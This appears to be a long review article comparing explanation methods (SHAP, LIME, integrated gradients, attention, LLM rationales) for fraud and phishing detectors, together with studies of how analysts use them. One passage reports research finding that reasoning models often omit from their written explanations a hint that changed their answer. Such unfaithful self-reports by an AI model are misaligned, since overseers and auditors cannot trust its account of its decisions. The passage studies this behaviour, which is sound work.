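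*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, which applies this formula to classifiers. Its main advantage, as Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) explain in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, is that it is the only method of dividing a score into one number per cue that meets three conditions. The numbers add up to the score, a missing cue gets no credit, and a cue never loses credit when the model changes to give it more effect. Some importance measures in common tree software fail the third condition. When Lundberg and colleagues changed a small medical model so that coughing had more effect, two of those measures gave coughing less credit.

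The SHAP values of 0.34 for urgency and 0.44 for the payment request don't show how much the score depends on the two cues appearing together. Urgency alone adds 0.08 and a payment request alone adds 0.18. The other 0.52, two thirds of the rise, appears only when both are present, and SHAP splits it equally between them. An analyst who sees 0.34 next to urgency might expect an urgent email with no payment request to score 0.36, but it would score 0.10.

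Lundberg and colleagues also define interaction values, which list the effect of a combination of features separately. In this example, the values are 0.08 for urgency, 0.18 for the payment request and 0.52 for the pair. The drawback is that the list gets long, since a model with 35 features has 595 pairs. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) extends the calculation to larger groups of features, which makes the list even longer.

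How much the combination matters also depends on the scale. For boosted trees, SHAP usually divides the log-odds instead of the probability. In log-odds, the score in the example rises by 5.28, and the combination accounts for only 1.08 of that, or 20%, although it accounts for most of the rise in probability. A model that added the two cues' log-odds would already give an email with both cues a 58% probability of fraud. An explanation should therefore state whether it divides the log-odds or the probability.

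### How TreeSHAP fills in unknown cues

The formula needs a score for emails in which some cues are unknown, but a classifier can't run with blank inputs. Lundberg and colleagues solved this for trees with TreeSHAP. It follows the email's own branch when a tree splits on a known cue, but if the cue is unknown, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training emails.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 training emails are urgent, and 50 of those request payment. Of the other 900, 90 request payment. The tree splits on urgency first, and it scores payment requests 0.80 if they are urgent and 0.20 if they are not. If the only known feature is that an email requests payment, TreeSHAP weights these two scores by the shares of all training emails that are urgent and non-urgent, which gives 10% × 0.80 + 90% × 0.20, or 0.26.

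Applying the formula directly to Adjei and Ayivor's 35 features would require about 34 billion sets of features. TreeSHAP avoids this by going through each tree once and tracking what share of the sets reaches each end point. It counts sets of different sizes separately because the formula weights them differently. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) points out that only the features on the path to an end point affect its part of the calculation, so a tree eight questions deep has at most eight such features per end point. The model's score is a sum over trees, so each feature's SHAP value is the sum of its values for the individual trees. Lundberg and colleagues could explain a 1,000-tree model's score for one case in 0.08 seconds, with each tree ten questions deep.

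A second version of TreeSHAP does not use the branch shares and instead fills in unknown cues from a set of comparison emails, called the background data. The choice of version and background data can completely change the explanation. The email in this table has both cues and scores 0.80 in every row.

| How the method fills in unknown cues | Starting score | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From emails with neither cue | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
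| From all 1,000 training emails | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| From payment requests that are not urgent | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Branch shares, tree asks about urgency first | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Branch shares, tree asks about payment first | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

The last two rows are the most troubling because, for every possible email, the two trees produce the same score, yet urgency is the main cue in one explanation and the payment request in the other. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) explains that the branch-share version depends on a tree's internal structure, while the background version depends only on the model's inputs and outputs. This makes the background version easier to defend for explaining alerts.

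The first three rows disagree for a better reason, since they are answers to different questions. Someone in accounts who handles payment requests all day wants to know why this one stood out. Using ordinary payment requests as the background gives a useful answer, the urgency, while using all mail attributes much of the alert to the email being about money.

### Cues that occur together

Cues are often correlated. For example, emails with many payment words also tend to mention sums of money. Filling in one cue without regard to the others can create impossible emails, such as one with no links but a newly registered link domain. The alternative is to fill in values that usually accompany the known ones, but *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can give credit to a feature the model does not use. In the paper's example, a linear model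 used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict deaths. This method also gave credit to body mass index because it is correlated with those inputs.

Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they set the features with the highest SHAP values to their averages, one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the method that ignores correlations, because the other method gave some credit to features that did not affect the model's output. An analyst asking why a particular detector flagged an email likewise needs to know which features affected that detector's output. Chen and colleagues suggest using the method that accounts for correlations to check for bias, since it can show that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its developers left out.

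A method's name does not always show which calculation it uses. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that KernelSHAP, the version that works with any model, is meant to use the realistic calculation but in practice approximates the other.

Correlated features also make explanations change when a model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, trace this to how boosting works. If two features carry nearly the same information, the first tree picks one almost arbitrarily. The errors that tree leaves slightly favour the same feature in later trees, and its advantage grows. After retraining, the other feature may rank higher, so an analyst could see "payment words" at the top of an alert one month and "sums of money" the next, even though the alert's score is the same.

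Adding more trees to a single model made its feature rankings less consistent. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the usual method of keeping the best single model scored 0.958 for consistency, while one very large model scored 0.938. Averaging the SHAP values of many separately trained models raised the score to about 0.98. On a breast cancer dataset, averaging had a much larger effect, raising the score from 0.376 to 0.925. The averaged values are a good summary of what the data support, but they explain an alert only if the organisation also averages the models' scores, rather than relying on one model to raise it.

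*When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) reports that SHAP rankings on fraud data had a near-perfect stability of 0.99 for XGBoost and 0.50 for a neural network. It compared rankings across 30 samples of test transactions, so the XGBoost result shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the sample, but not that it would stay the same after retraining. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared different models of credit-card default and found that the strongest and weakest features kept their ranks while others moved around, which makes the middle of a SHAP list the least trustworthy part.

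### LIME and the slope around one case

LIME builds its simple model of the classifier in five steps. For an email, they are:

1. Make many copies of the email, each with some words deleted at random.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which words are still there.
5. Report the words with the largest weights in the linear model.

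For a row in a table, LIME changes the values instead of deleting words. It alters copies of the input at random, so two runs can produce different weights.

The example with two cues has only four possible copies. Suppose the original counts fully, a copy with one cue removed counts half, and a copy with neither counts a tenth. The linear model then gives urgency a weight of 0.50 and the payment request 0.60. These add up to about 1.1, although the two cues together raised the score by only 0.78, and the linear model predicts an impossible probability of −0.33 for an email with neither cue. This error has little effect on LIME's fit because such an email is far from the original and so counts only a tenth.

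LIME's weights are still informative. Removing only the urgency would lower the real score by 0.60, and removing only the payment request would lower it by 0.70. Its weights are closer to those drops than SHAP's values are. A LIME weight roughly describes how much the score would change if the cue changed a little or disappeared, while a SHAP value is the cue's share of a total. If all four copies counted equally, LIME would give 0.34 and 0.44, the same as SHAP, so the entire difference comes from LIME giving closer copies more weight. Bhusal and colleagues make the same point about the general version of SHAP, which also fits a linear model to altered cases but weights them by the Shapley formula instead of by closeness.

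Nadeem and colleagues compared the two methods on network traffic. They trained boosted trees to recognise connections from infected computers and explained 140 of the results. One was a false alarm, for which the methods gave these numbers, shown without their signs:

| Feature of the connection | SHAP | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connection state | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Bytes sent by the source | 0.18 | 0.00 |
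| Start time | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Destination port | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Source port | 0.11 | 0.17 |

SHAP's two most important features were almost irrelevant according to LIME, and only the start time was in the top three of both. The two methods disagreed more than average in this case, as the disagreement rate for the top three features across all 140 connections was 25.5%.

LIME gave nearly all of the connections very low weights on every feature. Nadeem and colleagues interpret this as a sign that LIME had low confidence in the prediction given the surrounding cases. They warn against concluding that no feature matters much and that similar connections should therefore get the same verdict. A linear model can also have small weights because the classifier's score rises and falls nearby in a way that no straight line fits. LIME's software gives a measure of how well the line fits, and an alert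 should show it along with the weights.

A nine-node decision tree trained on the same data had a balanced accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 86.4% for the boosted trees. Anyone could predict how the tree would classify a new connection by following the path, but the SHAP and LIME lists did not make that possible for the boosted trees.

Such disagreement is normal. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method makes assumptions, so asking which of two explanations is correct usually means asking which assumptions suit the question.

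An expert's judgment also can't settle which explanation of an alert is accurate. Bhusal and colleagues applied seven explanation methods to an alert about a sequence of ten events in a server log. Three put the most weight on the first event, the routine receipt of a block of data, while others counted it as evidence against an anomaly. A security expert with over ten years' experience said that this event should not have been a top choice. The expert may well be right about the log, but the model could still have relied on that event, in which case the explanations that ranked it first were accurate.

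### A test against logistic regression

Researchers can test an explanation method on a model whose calculation they already know. Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues did this in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (2021), using a logistic regression trained on 24 features of the IEEE-CIS card transactions. They treated the ten features with the largest weights as the correct answer, then explained one transaction with LIME and SHAP. LIME's top ten included seven of those features, and SHAP's included eight.

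This is weak evidence for either method. The methods differ by one feature on one transaction, and ten features picked at random from 24 would match about four. The logistic regression also had an AUC of 0.533, barely better than guessing, so we can learn little about fraud from its weights.

The largest weights are also the wrong standard for judging an explanation of a single transaction. Chen and colleagues show that in a linear model, the background version of SHAP gives each feature a value equal to its weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average. If a transaction has an average amount, the amount contributes nothing, however large its weight is. A perfect explanation of that transaction could therefore fail a test based on the largest weights. A better test would compare SHAP and LIME with the exact contributions over hundreds of transactions.

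The study's timings are more useful. They show the seconds needed to explain one transaction, with 600 or 4,000 background transactions for SHAP.

| Model | SHAP, 600 | SHAP, 4,000 | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 3.8 | 26 | 4.4 |
| Neural network | 6.3 | 34 | 4.4 |
| Random forest | 23 | 222 | 4.6 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 120 | 242 | 5.2 |

Psychoula and colleagues recommend SHAP with 600 background transactions as the best compromise, with a running time close to LIME's. The running times were close for the logistic regression and the neural network, but for boosted trees SHAP took 23 times as long as LIME. The study used a general version of SHAP that works with any model. TreeSHAP took a fraction of a second on a model with ten times as many trees, so explaining boosted trees doesn't have to take two minutes.

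They also tried backgrounds of only normal or only fraudulent transactions. The explanations of the simpler models stayed fairly consistent, while those of the random forest, the boosted trees and the neural network changed more. LIME was fast throughout, but its linear model often did not match the classifier's score, which they attribute to the many categorical columns in the data.

### Highlighted words

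For a transformer, the cues are tokens. SHAP and LIME can hide some tokens and measure how the score changes, and the result usually appears as the email with its words coloured. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses SHAP this way on a newsletter that a phishing detector had wrongly passed as legitimate, colouring words that raised the score differently from words that lowered it.

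An email of 100 tokens has too many combinations of hidden tokens to try them all, so the methods use a sample. Hiding words also changes what the remaining words mean. Without "not", "Do not pay today" becomes an instruction to pay. Most of the shortened emails are also unlike anything in the network's training data.

A third method, integrated gradients, estimates each token's effect on the score without deleting words. It starts from a blank version of the email's embeddings and moves in small steps to the real ones. At each step it measures how sensitive the score is to each token, and then it adds up the effects across all the steps.

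In *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, Sajad (2025) applied all three methods to a short email that a fine-tuned DistilBERT classified as phishing with 99% confidence. The email claimed a security team had found "unauthorized actions linked to your account". It gave the reader 30 minutes to confirm their identity and threatened legal action and loss of service.

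All three methods gave "your" the highest value. They agreed less about other words:

| Word | LIME | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| team | −0.016 | +0.115 |
| to | −0.027 | +0.105 |
| actions | −0.017 | +0.104 |

The methods use different scales, so the sizes are not comparable, but the signs should be. According to LIME, "team" made the email look less like phishing, but according to integrated gradients it made the email look more like phishing. None of the three words was among SHAP's top ten.

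LIME's values were also tiny, with a maximum of 0.054, but the words could still be important. When an email contains several warning signs, the score stays high after any one of them is removed, so a method that measures the effect of small changes gives each word a low value.

Sajad then deleted "security" and misspelled some other words. DistilBERT still classified the email as phishing, with 96% confidence, but the integrated-gradients value of the first "your" on the list fell from +0.14 to −0.49. A second DistilBERT, trained on misspelled text, had steadier explanations. This is promising, but Sajad judged it by eye on two altered versions of one email rather than measuring it.

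### Attention weights

Attention weights are convenient to use as an explanation because the network has already calculated how much of each token goes into the others. Adjei and Ayivor use DistilBERT's weights this way, but researchers have disputed for years whether such weights explain anything.

Several features of the calculation support the critics. Attention weights have no sign, so "account" could have a high weight even if it makes the email look safe. The weights in each row add up to 1, so some word gets a high weight even in a harmless email. DistilBERT has 72 sets of weights, and whoever draws the picture has to select or average them. After the first layer, the embedding at the position of "payment" already contains information from other words, so a high weight there may reflect something elsewhere in the email. Critics have also shown, mostly on older and simpler networks,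 that very different weights can often produce almost the same verdict.

Defenders reply that those alternative weights are artificial and that a network might never learn them in training. They also argue that a decision can have more than one valid explanation. Both sides can accept that the weights are part of the calculation, since they determine which information moves where, but they disagree about whether a high weight on a word means that the word changed the verdict.

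To test whether the highlighted words influence the score, developers can remove them and check whether the score falls further than it does after removing the same number of other words. Adjei and Ayivor describe the high weights as showing the "impact" of financial keywords but report no such test. Until someone runs it on a given detector, its attention picture is best treated as a hint for developers and not shown to analysts.

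### Written rationales

A language model can turn a list of words into a sentence, but the sentence may describe phishing in general rather than the specific alert. In Sajad's system, a small second model receives DistilBERT's classification, its confidence and LIME's top ten words, and is instructed to relate them to common phishing tactics. It has no access to DistilBERT. One email threatened the reader with "permanent account deletion" unless they reset a password. LIME found that "deletion" and "reset" had lowered the phishing score, which is odd enough for a developer to look into. The written summary included urgency and "clickbait keywords" but not the fact that those two words had lowered the score.

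A prompted language model writes both the verdict and the rationale, so the reasons it gives may not be the ones that affected the verdict. Researchers often test this by adding a hint that points to a particular answer, selecting the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) did this with 12 reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. The models acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of the 10,276 cases in which it changed their answer, or 69.7%. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

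The rates depend on the marking method. A second method gave DeepSeek's model 97.6% and lowered another model's rate from 81.0% to 71.9%. Mentioning a hint is also a lenient test, because a model can mention it and still misdescribe its effect. Even so, almost a third of the explanations did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments with the same pattern. In fraud detection, a hint might be a line in an email claiming that a security scan has already cleared it. The line could influence the verdict without appearing in the explanation.

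Mayne and colleagues, who found that rationales help predict a model's other decisions, provide the best evidence on the other side. They also found that a model's own rationale was consistently more useful for predicting its behaviour than one from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. They conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

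These results conflict with, but don't fully refute, the argument by Herrewijnen and colleagues that a model has no information about its own decision process when it writes an explanation. A model that associates Gmail addresses with fraud will tend to use that association both when it classifies an email and when it writes about one, so its rationale could predict its behaviour even if it has no information about how it made the classification. Such a rationale may be enough for an analyst who only wants to know how the detector treats similar emails, but it isn't enough for an auditor who needs a record of how the detector reached one decision.

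The share of rationales that misled every predictor fell from about 15% for the smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested to between 6% and 9% for the leading ones. The tasks included medical, income and moral decisions, but none involved fraud.

The closest test on phishing used only 40 emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* calculated SHAP values for the words behind each verdict and each written explanation, then measured how similar the two lists were. On phishing, two Llama models scored 0.97 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, while Wizard 7B, the most accurate of the three, scored 0.12. In one case, Llama 7B scored 0.99 while explaining that a fake survey from Chase Bank was legitimate. A high score shows that the same words influenced the verdict and the explanation, but not that the stated reasons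 were the real ones or that they were good.

### The same alert with features and with words

Sajad's email about unauthorized actions shows what each kind of explanation offers an analyst. With a transformer, LIME would highlight "your", "identity", "unauthorized" and "confirm". A feature-based model might produce a list like this one, in which the sender's history and the contributions are invented:

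| Named feature | Value | Contribution to log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threatening words | 3 | +1.4 |
| First message from this address | yes | +1.1 |
| Deadline | 30 minutes | +0.8 |
| Number of links | 0 | −0.5 |

The second row is the most useful because the analyst can check it in the mail log and could not have learned it from the email. The highlighted words only point to text the analyst can already see, which helps in a long email with one suspicious sentence but adds little here. "Your" is also a poor reason for an alert, since it appears in a huge share of legitimate mail. It probably matters in combination with "account" and "identity", but the colours don't show this.

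Named features can be just as unhelpful. In one of Adjei and Ayivor's rankings, CatBoost's strongest signals included average word length, which no analyst can investigate. For the email about Johns-Deleon, a feature list would consist mostly of zeros, while a word-based explanation could at least highlight "Pmnt".

Neither kind of explanation shows that a cue caused the fraud. Sarpong and Commey stress that most of these methods measure associations relative to a reference, and that treating those associations as causes requires assumptions that researchers rarely state. If a criminal removed the deadline from the email, the score would fall, but the email would be just as fraudulent. Similarly, mentions of visas were a strong sign of deception in the study of job advertisements, but mentioning a visa does not make an employer dishonest.

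The explanations also do not show that the alert is right. SHAP values add up to the score whether or not the score is correct, and the explanation for the false alarm in the network-traffic study was as orderly as any other. To find out whether a payment request is genuine, the analyst still has to call the supplier on a known number. Only tests with people can establish whether either display leads to better decisions.

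Explanations can also be abused. Nadeem and colleagues review research in which small changes to an input altered either the explanation or the verdict while leaving the other unchanged. An attacker could therefore evade a detector and hide how they did it, and a company could choose an explanation that makes an unfair model look fair. Criminals can also use accurate explanations to learn which cues to avoid and to help them reconstruct the model. An organisation can reduce that risk by showing the full list of cues only to its own analysts and auditors, and by giving senders and customers only the detail they need to challenge a decision.

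## Testing whether explanations help analysts

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see the detector's score and an explanation with people who see only the score. An analyst who sees a list of cues next to an alert usually sees the score as well, so if that analyst makes better decisions than a colleague who sees neither, the score alone may be the reason.

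Many studies don't test whether people decide better with a model's predictions and explanations than with its predictions alone. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes one in which five anaesthetists judged which patients were at risk of low oxygen during surgery. They did better with a model and its SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone, but nobody saw the model's predictions without the explanations. In other studies, people predict what a model will do or say whether they like an explanation. Neither task is part of an analyst's job, and good results on such tests have not reliably meant better decisions.

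### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

The closest tests of fraud review took place at one large online retailer. Jesus, Bento and colleagues ran the first (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021), and Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022) ran a revised version. Both teams included employees of Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. The retailer's random forest scores every order from 0 to 1,000. In the data for the second experiment, the retailer automatically approved orders scoring under 500 (82%) and rejected those above 617 (3%). Analysts review the orders in between, where the model is least certain. The same three professional analysts, the retailer's whole available team, took part in both experiments.

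In each experiment, the analysts reviewed several sets of orders, called arms, with different information on the screen for each arm. In the explanation arms, they saw each order's data, its score and the six features that contributed most to the score. Features that raised the score were shown in red, and those that lowered it in green. The features came from TreeSHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a simpler method that follows an order's path through a tree and credits each split with the change in the average score.

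In the 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues, half of the orders were fraudulent. The analysts were right about 62.0% of orders when they saw only the data, 51.0% when they also saw the model's score, and 56.5 to 59.7% when they saw an explanation as well. Explanations raised accuracy by 6 to 9 points over the score alone, but left it below the accuracy with only the data. Jesus and colleagues call the gain an improvement but note that it was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as significant. Pooling the three kinds of explanation gives a gain of about 7 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 15.

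Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real share of fraud among reviewed orders, 15%, and used 500 orders per arm instead of 200 or 300. They let analysts escalate a doubtful order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They also added two arms with fake explanations, one listing random features and one listing irrelevant details such as the seconds in the order's timestamp. Finally, they judged decisions by percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

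regret = [(β + δλ) × value of legitimate orders rejected + α × value of frauds approved] ÷ [(1 + λ) × value of all legitimate orders]

Here λ is the value of a customer's future purchases, which the team put at 3 times the current order. A wrong rejection has a probability β = 0.5 of losing the sale and δ = 0.1 of losing the customer for good, so it costs 0.8 times the order's value on average. An approved fraud costs α = 3 times the order's value, which covers the lost goods, fees and the further fraud that lax checks attract.

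Suppose analysts review 100 orders of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. The possible revenue is 4 × $8,500, or $34,000. If the analysts reject 10 legitimate orders, they lose $800, and if they approve 7 fraudulent ones, they lose another $2,100. Their regret is the total loss of $2,900 divided by the possible revenue, or 8.5%. Approving every order would lose $4,500, for a regret of 13.2%.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Mean time | Accuracy | Recall | Escalated |
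| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

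Seeing the score made the analysts much faster without significantly changing regret. About 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from escalating fewer orders, because the times include ten minutes for each escalation. Adding an explanation slowed the analysts down again, significantly for TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, and none of the explanations significantly reduced regret. Explanations that used random features did about as well as real ones.

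LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, which shows why the choice of measure matters. Accuracy counts a wrongly rejected $20 order the same as an approved $2,000 fraud. Approving every order would have been about 85% accurate, better than any arm in the table.

The analysts nevertheless felt more confident with explanations. They chose the top confidence rating for 12% of orders with data only, 24% with the score, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increase over the score alone was significant for TreeInterpreter and LIME. The analysts also noticed that the fake explanations were poor and rated the information much lower, but their decisions were no worse. An organisation that chose between these displays by surveying its analysts would probably have picked LIME.

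Most of the apparent conflict between the two experiments comes from one arm. The middle column below applies the 2021 recall and false-positive rates to a sample with 15% fraud.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy in 2021 | 2021, recalculated for 15% fraud | Accuracy in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |
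| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |

After this adjustment, the results differ by less than three points in every row except the score alone, where they differ by ten. The benefit of explanations in 2021 therefore depends on an unusually poor result for the score alone, which was tested on only 200 orders. That result may have been due to chance, or the analysts may have needed time to get used to the score.

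Neither experiment provides much evidence about analysts in general, because people differ widely in how they handle alerts. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), three analysts who worked through the same unranked security alerts escalated 62%, 24% and 17% of them. With three people, one person's habits can change the average more than an explanation does.

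The order of the arms is a more serious problem. In the 2022 study, the analysts first saw only data, then the score, then the explanations one kind at a time, with the fake ones last. The share of orders they approved rose from 72% with data only to 86% in the last arms. They may have become more lenient as the study went on, which would also lower recall in the later arms. The team suggests that they also got better at ignoring explanations.

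The 2022 arms had only about 75 frauds each, so the drop in recall from 49% to 38% with TreeSHAP amounts to about eight frauds. A real harm or benefit of that size could easily go undetected. The analysts also got no feedback on their mistakes. They do get it at work, and it might have taught them when to trust an explanation. The finding that decisions were slower has better support, and an organisation adding SHAP lists to its review screen should at least check whether its own analysts slow down.

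### When an explanation adds little

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested SHAP with far more people. The participants were mainly students, and the alerts came from census and school records rather than from Rabobank, the Dutch bank where van Ipenburg works.

In an experiment by Weerts and colleagues, 102 undergraduates looked at people whom a random forest had predicted to earn over $50,000 a year and judged whether each prediction was right. They first saw five facts about the person and the model's confidence score, then the SHAP values as well. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it, and an equivalence test supported the conclusion that the true difference was smaller than five percentage points. This is stronger evidence of a negligible effect than the fraud experiments provide, although the test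 treated 978 pairs of answers as independent when they came from the same students and the same ten cases. SHAP also had little to add in this task because five facts are easy to read without an explanation.

Another 57 people, mostly graduate students, judged predictions about school mathematics results from 13 facts. SHAP again made no significant difference, but the 95% interval ran from halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6, so it could still have helped or hurt substantially. The explanations did change how people reasoned. For one pupil, 11 of 29 participants mentioned absences when a SHAP value highlighted them, compared with 2 of 20 who saw no SHAP values. But drawing attention to a fact is not enough to improve a decision if the fact doesn't help people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

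*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures how much an explanation could improve decisions beyond what people already achieve without it. In a reanalysis of earlier experiments, explanations reliably helped people judge whether a text was deceptive. They did little to help people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained hardly any useful information that people had missed. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they missed.

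Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that their model relied on the same signals as the analysts. If so, the analysts would learn little from a list of those signals. Analysts reviewing email are more likely to learn something new from the sender's history than from a list of payment words.

### A trial with 167 security analysts

A written rationale can supply facts that an analyst has not looked up, but it usually comes with a verdict, which makes its own effect hard to measure. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that classifies emails employees have reported as suspicious and writes a short reason for each verdict. Bono works for Microsoft. The participants were 167 security analysts from outside the company, who each classified 25 emails. Bono randomly assigned them to three groups:

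| Group | Analysts | Order of emails | Verdicts and rationales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 52 | Random | Hidden |
| Blind | 59 | Emails flagged by the agent first | Hidden |
| Aware | 56 | Emails flagged by the agent first | Shown |

The Blind group did not know that an AI system had sorted their emails, so comparing it with the Control group shows the effect of the order. The Aware group saw the system's verdicts, its rationales and figures on its accuracy, and comparing it with the Blind group shows the combined effect of this information. No group saw verdicts without rationales, so the trial can't show whether adding rationales to the verdicts helped.

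Bono's main result is that Aware analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as Control analysts. Bono calculated this figure for a procedure in which the agent closes every email it considers harmless and analysts read only the rest. No analyst worked at that rate in the trial, because they all went through their full queues.

Much of the productivity gain comes from the filtered queue. Of the 93 emails, 11 were malicious, and the agent classified all 93 correctly. Someone who reads only those 11 sees about 8.5 times as many threats per email as someone who reads all 93. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the filtered queue and 17% to the verdicts and rationales. By that division, filtering alone would make analysts about 5.6 times as productive, and adding the verdicts and rationales would raise this to 6.5.

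The gain also shrinks when the agent makes mistakes and threats are more common. If precision and recall are 80%, close to Microsoft's internal measurements, and 20% of emails are malicious, the factor falls to 3.1.

The accuracy results depend on the same calculation. F1 rose from 53% for the Control group to 93% for the Aware group, and precision rose from 42% to 100%. The Aware group's precision had to be 100%, because under this procedure the analysts would receive only malicious emails. With an 80% accurate agent, recall was 70% in the Aware group and 79% in the Control group. Adjusting for the analysts' experience reduced the difference to 4 points, which was not significant. But Bono had suggested counting recall as unchanged only if it stayed within a margin of 3 points, and the trial doesn't establish that the loss was that small.

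These results are good evidence that sorting a queue saves time when most reports are harmless. A much simpler detector could do the sorting, even one that gives no explanations.

### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a model's wrong answer when a person would have done better without the model. Because the agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails, Bono planted false verdicts. Each queue included one malicious email that the agent appeared to have cleared and one harmless email that it appeared to have flagged. Each false verdict came with a plausible rationale that did not obviously conflict with the email.

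Aware analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had supposedly cleared, compared with 17% in the Control group. They were not significantly more likely to accept the planted false alarms (54% compared with 48%), and they spent 53% more time on malicious emails. Bono concludes that they did not simply agree when the agent called an email malicious. The danger came from benign verdicts, which discouraged them from looking further.

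Some of this trust was reasonable, since Bono had told the Aware group that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The order of the emails may also have contributed, because the cleared emails came after the flagged ones in the Aware group's queue, when analysts may have been tired or expected to find nothing more. The Blind group's results on the same emails would show how much the order mattered, but Bono compares only the Aware and Control groups on the planted mistakes.

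Bono takes the result as support for letting the agent close emails without human review, because analysts who see its verdict will mostly agree with it. But the Aware analysts still caught 54% of the planted misses, while nobody would catch a malicious email that the agent had closed. An organisation could instead have analysts read a random sample of cleared emails without showing them the verdict. Control analysts, who did not see the verdict, caught 83% of the planted misses.

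In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor organisations for attacks. They rated over-reliance on the models as the highest of five risks of using language models, which also included invented facts and data leaks. A few admitted that they don't always check a model's output. They blamed time pressure, fatigue, lack of expertise and habit. The habit forms because each time an unchecked answer turns out fine, the next check seems less necessary.

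One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Analysts used to spend their time on false alarms and now worry about the real attacks that a trusted model misses.

Many of the interviewees wanted reasons and sources so that they could check the model's answers, but others doubted that this would prevent blind trust. They said that a language model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer and that its citations are not always reliable. These opinions come from people who volunteered to discuss language models, but they fit the trial, where every planted mistake that the Aware analysts accepted came with a false rationale.

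### Four ways to show an explanation

The form of an explanation may also matter. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four displays in a study of 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each display, as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false alarm. One of the displays was counterfactual. It described what would have changed the AI's recommendation, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats.

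| Display | Accuracy | Time per alert | Reported workload (0–100) | Trust score (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence bar with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 |

Every group had some form of explanation, but a confidence bar is close to a score alone. Adding an optional rationale to the bar raised accuracy by 17 percentage points and added less than a second per alert. This is the most favourable result for explanations among these studies. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to only about 16 of the 96 decisions made with each display. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the optional rationale and the counterfactual display.

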